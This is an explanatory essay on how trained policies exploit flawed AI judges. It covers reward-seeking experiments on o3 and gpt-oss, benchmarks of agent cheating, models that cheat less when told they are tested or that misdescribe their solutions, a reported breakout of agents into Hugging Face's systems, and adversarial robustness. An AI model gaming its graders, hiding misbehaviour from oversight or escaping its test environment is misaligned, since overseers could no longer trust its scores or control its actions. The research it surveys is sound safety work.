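Noise and unfamiliar outputs can cause a judge to make errors even if the policy has no information about how the judge works. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy has some information about what the judge accepts and uses it to choose what to write. The policy only needs to aim for a high score to do this, and need not be hostile to its developers.

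The three views differ on how often trained models aim for the judge's errors. A policy that finds these errors only by trial and error will probably never sample a very rare one. But a policy that can predict them may produce the same rare error at the first opportunity, even if training has never rewarded it, so the error's rarity among ordinary outputs gives little protection.

### What a KL limit does to a policy with aim

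Suppose a judge gives its highest score to a set of worthless outputs with an ordinary probability q of one in a million. As in the heavy-tailed case, take a policy that produces outputs from this set in a share α of cases and otherwise behaves like the original model. When α is not small, the exact formula for its KL divergence is needed:

KL = α × log(α / q) + (1 − α) × log[(1 − α) / (1 − q)]

For α = 0.5, the first term is 6.56 and the second is −0.35, so moving half of all outputs into the set requires a divergence of about 6.2 nats. By the standard formula, best-of-n has the same divergence when n is about 1,360, but that many samples include an output from the set about 0.14% of the time. The policy that aims for the set therefore produces an output from it about 370 times as often at the same divergence.

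| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n with the same divergence | Share of its outputs in the set | Share for a policy with aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 6 | 0.0006% | 9.5% |
| 3 | n = 54 | 0.005% | 26% |
| 6.2 | n = 1,360 | 0.14% | 50% |
| 10 | n = 60,000 | 5.8% | 76% |

Best-of-n raises the probability of all high-scoring outputs, so nearly all of its divergence comes from outputs outside the set. It would need about 693,000 samples and a divergence of 12.4 nats to return an output from the set half the time.

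So a developer who has found best-of-n harmless up to 6 nats can't assume that a policy trained to the same divergence is harmless too. Even a limit of 1 nat would let the policy produce worthless outputs almost 10% of the time. But the calculation shows only what the limit permits. Ordinary reinforcement could in principle lead to the same policy without the model aiming for the judge's errors, but the model would first have to sample outputs from the set.

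### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we should not expect trained models to pursue reward by default. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, if the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza.

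Turner argues that the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy's parameters, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output. The policy needs no concept of reward. If the medical model is rewarded when it looks up a dose before answering, training strengthens the habit of looking up doses. It doesn't follow that the model comes to aim for the judge's approval. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right.

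In a related argument, Turner contrasts an AI that wants to make diamonds with one that wants its plans to receive a high evaluation for making diamonds. The second AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. The first uses its values to choose plans and has no reason to look for ones those values would wrongly favor, so it can have imperfect values without choosing the worst plan they would lead it to approve.

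If Turner is right, the theorems about agents that maximize a flawed score have little bearing on trained models. A policy doesn't search over all possible outputs, so it may never produce the ones a judge overrates most. Some of the results above fit this view well. One small Qwen model never wrote the keyword that would have earned it free rewards, and a language model that tried to raise a code judge's score over four revisions lowered it instead.

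In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, a family that also includes GRPO. The argument therefore doesn't cover algorithms that plan ahead using a model of the reward. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who says that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

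For language models, Turner's own account of training raises the more serious difficulty. Their training data includes a great deal about reward models, test suites and graders, so they can reason about how someone will score their work. If outputs that contain such reasoning earn more reward, training will strengthen the reasoning, just as it strengthens looking up doses. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

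### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

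Ordinary tests cannot measure this. A model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed, in four steps:

1. They invented two opposite preferences. For example, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops.
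2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents on each preference, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model under study on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions.

The measurement is a difference between two rates:

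gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers conveyed these preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognize it as a test. The documents must describe users as having the opposite preference, because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users like comprehensions too.

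To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then studied checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The model's average tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding evaluations rose during the run, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little.

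Another test involved honesty. The model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
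|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise far more often when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty and the grader did not. It had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before reading any documents, so the experiment mainly made it honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

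Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that training can produce the motive for adversarial Goodhart. They are weaker evidence that it can produce the ability, because the documents described what the grader rewards, whereas a policy that exploits a real judge has to discover the judge's mistakes itself. The results also come from checkpoints without the safety training that released models receive, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

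The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is not enough by itself to produce the effect, but it is only one replication on one model, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow. Training Olmo models against a flawed checker is still risky. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in the train puzzles learned to exploit a checker that accepted lists of names, which requires no concept of a grader.

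Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish weak graders from strong ones. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and increasingly so as training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had probably helped it score well. A monitor of internal activity in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader.

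In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) argues that this kind of motive explains a real incident. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Meinke, one of the researchers behind the belief experiments, points out that training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face. On this account, the agents worked out the break-in as a way to get a high score. That is plausible, but a general habit of persisting until a task is done could have led to the same behaviour, and the incident alone does not show which was the cause.

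### Why varied training may favor seeking reward

The average level of a trait changes during training in a way that evolutionary biologists describe with the Price equation. Let g be the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. If the update leaves the trait of each individual output unchanged, then

change in the average trait = covariance of g and the trait

Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs contain reasoning about the grader, and that these are rewarded 60% of the time and the rest 50%. For simplicity, suppose also that each update multiplies an output's probability by the average reward for its kind divided by the overall average, which starts at 0.51. Then g is 0.60/0.51 = 1.18 for outputs with the reasoning and 0.50/0.51 = 0.98 for the others. The covariance is 0.018, so the share of outputs with the reasoning rises from 10% to 11.8%. If the two reward rates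 stay the same, the share reaches 81% after 20 updates.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features of a model's internal activity during 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. The equation accurately predicted how the features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would become more or less common, but not by how much, because that correlation can change during training.

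Reasoning about the grader should become more common during training if it helps a model earn rewards, but so should a trick that works on only one kind of task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from earlier that year, hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, since that strategy can work in many environments.

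If a run of 1,000 steps is spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 steps of practice. A strategy that works in all of them gets 1,000, if what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. With 1,000 environments, the trick gets one step and the general strategy still gets 1,000.

*Physics of RL* studies this in a toy model. In each environment, an output either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with use, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. Reward-seeking always came to dominate given enough environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed. A log-log plot of the number of environments needed against the initial frequency of reward-seeking was approximately a straight line.

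The result assumes that reasoning about reward improves performance on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. The post also treats the two approaches as unrelated, so that getting better at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward in the same task, which it acknowledges is probably unrealistic. One commenter notes that arithmetic also generalizes well but is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favor every general skill that earns rewards, including the ones developers want, and the post's analysis doesn't determine which will prevail. The same commenter argues that reasoning about reward has a downside and may not be worth learning if a model needs the specific skill anyway.

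Under this hypothesis, adding environments should weaken the incentive to learn any single judge's peculiar errors, because each judge contributes fewer rewards. But it may also strengthen a general tendency to work out what the judge will reward, which a policy can apply to judges it has never encountered.

### Whether less cheating means less aiming

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between Turner's and Meinke's. It describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system that aims to perform well in training and evaluations. Some of the newest models cheat very little, although one might expect this trend to make cheating more common.

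*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted how often five models took prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. On December 1, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of cheating by agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

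| Test | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a DeepSeek-R1 model) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rates are not comparable across tests, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using, which is careless but hardly an attempt to fool a judge.

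Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios with five repeats each, or about 125 runs per model, so a rate of 0.8% is one run. Even if the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on these scenarios could be almost 4%. That would still be far below the worst models' rates, so the difference between companies is real, at least on this test.

The results also depend heavily on the scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports rates of about 10% and 30% for the same two models on another benchmark, which is still in development, and calls the findings very tentative.

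We would expect a low rate of cheating both from a model that does not care about the grader and from one that cares but thinks cheating will be caught. Meinke separates reward-hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, concludes that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke expects competent reward-seekers to behave well under oversight and badly when they think oversight is absent or flawed.

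The post by peralice offers some evidence on this. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but its behaviour depended much more on whether it was told that the environment was part of a benchmark.

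Meinke's argument predicts that pattern, but the added sentence may also indicate that the people running the test care about how the model behaves, and a model trying to do what they intend would respond the same way. Højmark and colleagues gave users and the grader opposite preferences to rule out this kind of explanation, which the added sentence does not rule out.

The remaining cheating may also be harder to see. peralice first thought the benchmark's grader was mistaken in marking the few Fable 5.2 runs it did as cheating, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed what its solutions did. Fable 5.2 also exploited known flaws in the scoring of a separate programming task. peralice concludes that the model exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to one kind of cheating.

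A test for cheating is itself a verifier, so it has false negatives too. If a test detects half of all cheating, a model that cheats in 20% of runs gets a measured rate of 10%. If a newer model cheats just as often but the test detects only a tenth of it, its measured rate is 2%. The fall in measured cheating could come from better behaviour, from better judgment about when cheating is worthwhile, or from cheating that tests miss. Repeating the experiment with contrasting beliefs on GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 would help separate the first two explanations, because a model that has stopped aiming for the grader should behave the same whatever it believes the grader rewards.

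## Whether higher ordinary accuracy makes a judge harder to fool

The three views also differ on what a developer gains by improving a judge's test score. If accuracy falls gradually under optimization, a judge that makes fewer errors on ordinary outputs should stay accurate under more optimization. If a strong optimizer finds errors however rare they are, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% may help very little. If the kind of error matters most, the gain depends on which errors the improvement removes.

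Researchers have studied this question longest in image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category such as "frog" or "truck". Like a judge, a classifier may receive inputs that someone designed to fool it.

### Clean and adversarial accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. It corresponds to a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs. Adversarial accuracy, or robust accuracy, is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly whatever an attacker does to them within a set limit. The limit is part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. A common limit lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people barely notice.

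Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny changes of this kind could make accurate networks give confident wrong answers. Many of the defences that followed did not work. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed a more reliable form of adversarial training. An attack repeatedly searches for the allowed change that most increases the classifier's error on a training image, and the classifier trains on each changed image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, called this the most successful approach so far.

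RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures both accuracies the same way for many models. The table shows some of its results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 8/255. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted that the newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
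| Jacobian regularization, a 2020 defence | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Mixture of an ordinary and a robust model (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The 2020 defence and the top-ranked model differ by about 0.1 points in clean accuracy and by more than 73 points in adversarial accuracy. Clean accuracy is therefore almost no guide to adversarial accuracy when training methods differ. Both accuracies are lower on harder tasks. The best model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, reaches 75.22% clean and 42.66% adversarial accuracy on RobustBench. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Bunzel lists a leading model with 78.80% clean and 62.12% adversarial accuracy, but the attack could change each pixel by only up to 4/255.

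Even these adversarial accuracies may be too high. Nobody can test every allowed change, so the leaderboard runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and counts the images the model still classifies correctly. One model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, enough for first place, but a different attack lowered its score to 73.10%. An older defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% in the same way. The maintainers of RobustBench welcome additional attacks because new defences may adapt to AutoAttack.

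### Why rare errors can lie close to every input

An ordinary test measures how often a judge makes errors, but an attacker's chance of fooling it depends on how far the nearest error is from the starting input. In high dimensions, that distance can be very small even when errors are very rare.

Suppose an input consists of 10,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier errs whenever a particular weighted sum of these numbers exceeds 3.09, with the weights scaled so that the sum also has standard deviation 1. The inputs it gets wrong then fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a random input falls there with probability 0.001.

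For a typical input, the weighted sum is near zero, so the boundary is about 3.1 standard deviations away. The input's length, the square root of the sum of its 10,000 squared values, is about 100. An attacker can therefore cause an error by changing the input by about 3% of its length.

Random changes are far less effective, because nearly all of a random change goes in directions that don't affect the sum. A random change of length 3.1 typically moves the sum by only about 0.03. Random changes to a typical input would need a length of about 100 to cause an error once in 1,000 attempts. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) similarly proves that, in a simple high-dimensional model, most inputs lie close to an error, yet random changes almost never reveal this.

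A half-space is the best case. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other set of errors with the same probability has a greater median distance from the inputs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves related limits for other kinds of data, which also hold for any shape of boundary between categories.

A policy moves a whole distribution of outputs instead of changing a single input. In this example, shifting all inputs by a distance t in the same direction has a KL divergence of t²/2, so 10 nats allow a shift of about 4.5. The table shows what happens if the shift goes straight towards the errors:

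| Error rate on ordinary inputs | Typical distance to the nearest error | Error rate after a shift of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 92% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 39% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 6% |

Making errors a million times rarer, from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, less than doubles their distance. It still helps, because the error rate after the shift falls from 92% to 6%. But most of the benefit comes at error rates too low to confirm with ordinary tests. By the 3/N rule, ruling out an error rate above one in a million takes about three million labeled samples without an error.

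### Accurate networks with errors nearby

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this effect on a task with an exact right answer. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions was on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. By the 3/N rule, its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million.

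A directed search nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, where every point is equally likely, so the errors were the same kind of input as the training data.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the error rate alone limits the average distance to the nearest error on this task. Their approximate formula gives a limit of about 0.23 for 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in 10 million. The measured distances for three quite different networks were all close to the limit, which suggests that moving the errors much further away would have required a lower error rate, not just a different network design.

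One of these networks also shows how a classifier can be extremely accurate without learning the task. It classified points by a weighted sum of their 500 squared coordinates, and could be perfect only if every weight was between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰. The errors from weights that are too high and too low cancel out at a random point, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't.

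With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 acceptable weights and made no errors. But when training started from a perfect solution, the network's average loss kept falling while its worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. A network's average performance can therefore improve while the network becomes easier to fool.

Real images follow this theory less closely. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. These errors were much closer than they had to be, so better training could move them farther away without lowering the error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere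 result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

### Accuracy on noisy images as a better guide

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the half-space calculation to real classifiers. They took an image, made many copies and added random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every color value. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies and the errors form a half-space, then

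distance from the original image to the nearest error = σ × z

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, z is 2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so noise with σ = 0.1 produces copies about 5.5 away from the original. If 1% of these copies are errors, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer than the copies.

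Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but their nearest errors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were mostly about as far away as this formula predicts. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both reduced errors in noise and increased the distance to the nearest error. Several published defences that later failed had not improved accuracy in noise, so testing them on noisy images would have revealed the problem.

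These results support the view that lower error makes a classifier harder to fool, but the relevant error rate is the one on noisy images. A developer could similarly test a judge on answers with random changes in wording and format, though this might not work as well because text has no exact equivalent of this noise. The connection is imperfect for images too. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and on MNIST it protected against small changes without improving accuracy in noise.

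### The claimed trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues argue that higher clean accuracy can even make a classifier easier to fool. In their example, an input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time. The attacker's changes are too small to reverse it.
- Many weak features each lean very slightly towards the correct class. With 10,000 of them, each can have an average of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1.

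A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of +0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier here can have both high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5%, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right by following the weak features against the strong one. When the strong feature is right, an attacker can create the same conflict by reversing the weak features, and the classifier will follow them to the wrong answer at least four times out of five. Its adversarial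 accuracy is therefore at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. For a clean accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%.

A judge could face the same choice. Suppose that a confident tone, tidy formatting and a long list of references each make a medical answer slightly more likely to be correct. A judge that uses all three may agree with doctors' marks more often than one that checks only the dose, but a policy can easily learn to produce all three in a wrong answer. The judge's higher test score would then come from the features that are easiest to fake, which fits the view that the kind of errors a judge makes matters more than how often it makes them.

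There is some evidence of a similar pattern in real classifiers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. By the paper's fitted formula, the change per color value needed to fool a model shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The paper suggests that a model which has to distinguish similar categories, such as breeds of dog, must be sensitive to small differences, and that an attacker can use this sensitivity.

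*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images from different categories are far enough apart in standard datasets for a classifier to be accurate on both ordinary images and images slightly altered to fool it. If so, the trade-off between the two comes from training methods, not the data. People also recognize images accurately despite small changes, which suggests that the two goals don't fundamentally conflict.

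But even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for some families of tasks, a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn to classify ordinary inputs perfectly, yet no algorithm achieves an average adversarial accuracy of even 51%. In these tasks, one feature always reveals the answer, but an attacker can easily change it. The other features also determine the answer, through a rule that the training examples do not reveal. Perfect test accuracy therefore does not show that a classifier has learned anything robust.

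### What raises both accuracies

In practice, robust classifiers still pay a price in clean accuracy. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, where such figures existed. On average, the robust models were 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. (The first two figures are for changes of up to 8/255 and the third for 4/255.)

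This price is not fixed, however. In a paper from 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a newer type of network on CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. They used adversarial training throughout, with changes of up to 8/255:

| Model and length of training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
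| Smaller model | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger model | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller model, trained three times as long | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger model, trained five times as long | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Adding data helped even more. Training the smaller model on a mix with 90% generated images, rather than on only the original images, raised its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and its adversarial accuracy from 56.9% to 73.8%. These four figures come from shorter training and a weaker attack. Placing more weight on robustness in training did not have the same effect, and beyond a certain point it slightly lowered both accuracies.

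Both accuracies can therefore rise together, but every model in this experiment was trained on attacks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has a higher clean accuracy than most robust models, but its adversarial accuracy is zero. If judges are similar, a larger judge with more training data will be harder to fool only when its training includes attempts to fool it.

### How far the analogy holds

A policy under training normally gets only a score from the judge. Most attackers of image classifiers have more information, because they can use the classifier's gradients, which show how a small change to each color value would affect the output.

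*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) showed that a search can succeed without gradients. The researchers took four robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for images on which two of them confidently disagreed, for example with one labeling an image a lion and the other a race car. An algorithm adjusted 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, using only the probabilities the classifiers assigned to the two labels. Each search tried 22 images per round for up to 500 rounds, or at most 11,000 images. The searches produced all 1,008 planned images, three for each combination of classifiers and labels.

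A policy can also write a completely different answer, and adversarial accuracy, which covers only small changes, offers no assurance about that. The images in this experiment were not slightly altered photographs either. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. A person's choice matched the majority of the others who judged the same image about 86% of the time, but each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time. The design fixed the classifiers' average at one half, because when two classifiers disagree about two labels, exactly one of them matches any given person. A single classifier could still have scored higher. In simulations, one that judged images as people do matched about 86% of their choices.

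The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because the search did not use them. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A classifier's size, clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy did not predict its agreement with people. However, all 17 were among the top models on the leaderboard, a narrow range in which a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. Still, training against small changes did not protect these classifiers from larger ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in language models, where a reward model withstood gradient-based attacks but a policy learned to exploit it during training.

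In other respects, a policy has a harder task than an image attacker. A KL penalty or a requirement to write fluently rules out most of the strings that might fool a judge. An image attacker can also use a different change for each picture, while a policy benefits most from a trick that works on many questions. These limits put some errors out of reach, but not necessarily the dangerous ones. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the image generator kept the images fairly natural, much as a fluency requirement would for text, and the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found were as likely as any other point on the sphere.

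The analogy is weakest on what counts as an error. Research on small image changes assumes that the correct label stays the same, so an ideal classifier ignores the changes. A judge has to ignore changes in style but notice changes in content, which may be just as small. For example, changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character and turns a correct medical answer into a dangerous one. Training a judge to ignore all small changes would therefore create new false positives.

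### Larger judges and judges that reason for longer

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust, but they compared models of the same type trained on the same data. Judges from different developers also differ in their training data and methods, and these differences may matter more than size. According to Gupta and Joshi, published attacks show that larger AI judges are not reliably harder to fool.

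There is less evidence on reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison in which policies learned to exploit non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored higher with a stronger "gold" judge, but partly by learning to fool that judge too. Without an independent check on true quality, we can't tell how much of the improvement was real.

Reasoning can also help the policy fool the judge. In the experiments with train puzzles, when models reasoned for longer, they more often listed the trains by name instead of finding a rule. Giving both the judge and the policy more time to reason may therefore make the judge more accurate on ordinary outputs without making it harder for that policy to fool.

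## What happened when models were trained against AI judges

Researchers have also tested judges directly by training a policy against an AI judge and tracking true quality separately. The judge's scores usually rose whether or not true quality did. True quality often kept improving until training ended when the judge was accurate, but with weaker judges it tended to level off and then slowly decline, and in some runs it collapsed.

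A judge's accuracy often falls gradually during training, but developers can't count on that. Most of the sudden collapses happened because the policy learned an easily written output that the judge accepted on almost any question. Accuracy fell more gradually when the judge's errors depended on the question, because the policy then had no single trick to learn.

### Outputs that fool a judge on any question

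Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker assessed each answer, and an AI judge then reviewed only those the checker had rejected, to find correct ones written in an unusual format. To track true quality, the researchers had GPT-4o compare 1,000 answers from each checkpoint with the known solutions. On a sample of these comparisons, GPT-4o and two human annotators agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance-level and 1 is full agreement).

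Adding one judge, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, to the rules raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. The researchers then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. Its precision on answers the rules had rejected rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

The policy trained against the improved judge did worse. The rewards matched GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 steps, then jumped while GPT-4o accepted fewer and fewer answers. The policy had begun to write a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. The same thing happened at about step 400 on another set of mathematics problems and at about step 200 on science questions. In the science run, the policy's best score on a separate test was 35.9%, compared with 36.4% before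 training and 41.4% after training with the rules alone.

A collapse can look sudden even if the trick spreads at a steady rate. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a lone brace at first, and each training step multiplies the odds of a lone brace by 1.1. After 48 steps, lone braces make up 1% of outputs, and accuracy has hardly changed. After another 48 steps they make up half, and after 48 more they make up 99%.

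Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tested the judges on 13 kinds of worthless or manipulative answers. The fine-tuned judge accepted lone symbols 29.5% of the time and the original judge 23.6%, yet no policy exploited the original. The researchers suggest that their policies were too weak to do so. Chance could also explain this, since the same model did exploit a similar flaw in the fine-tuned judge.

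The verifier xVerify-3B accepted lone symbols only 0.2% of the time, and over 550 training steps its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. xVerify-3B is a *discriminative* verifier, which gives its verdict directly, while the 1.5-billion-parameter judge is *generative* and writes out its reasoning first. Huang, Zeng and colleagues argue that a manipulative answer can steer the written reasoning. However, another generative judge, general-verifier, accepted gibberish 18.1% of the time, and policies trained against it still beat those trained with the rules alone on the second set of mathematics problems and on science.

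Gupta and Joshi report similar collapses. In one run, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty outputs within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge to reject outputs it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses of this kind on two datasets. But a new search still found outputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

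### Slower losses with rubrics

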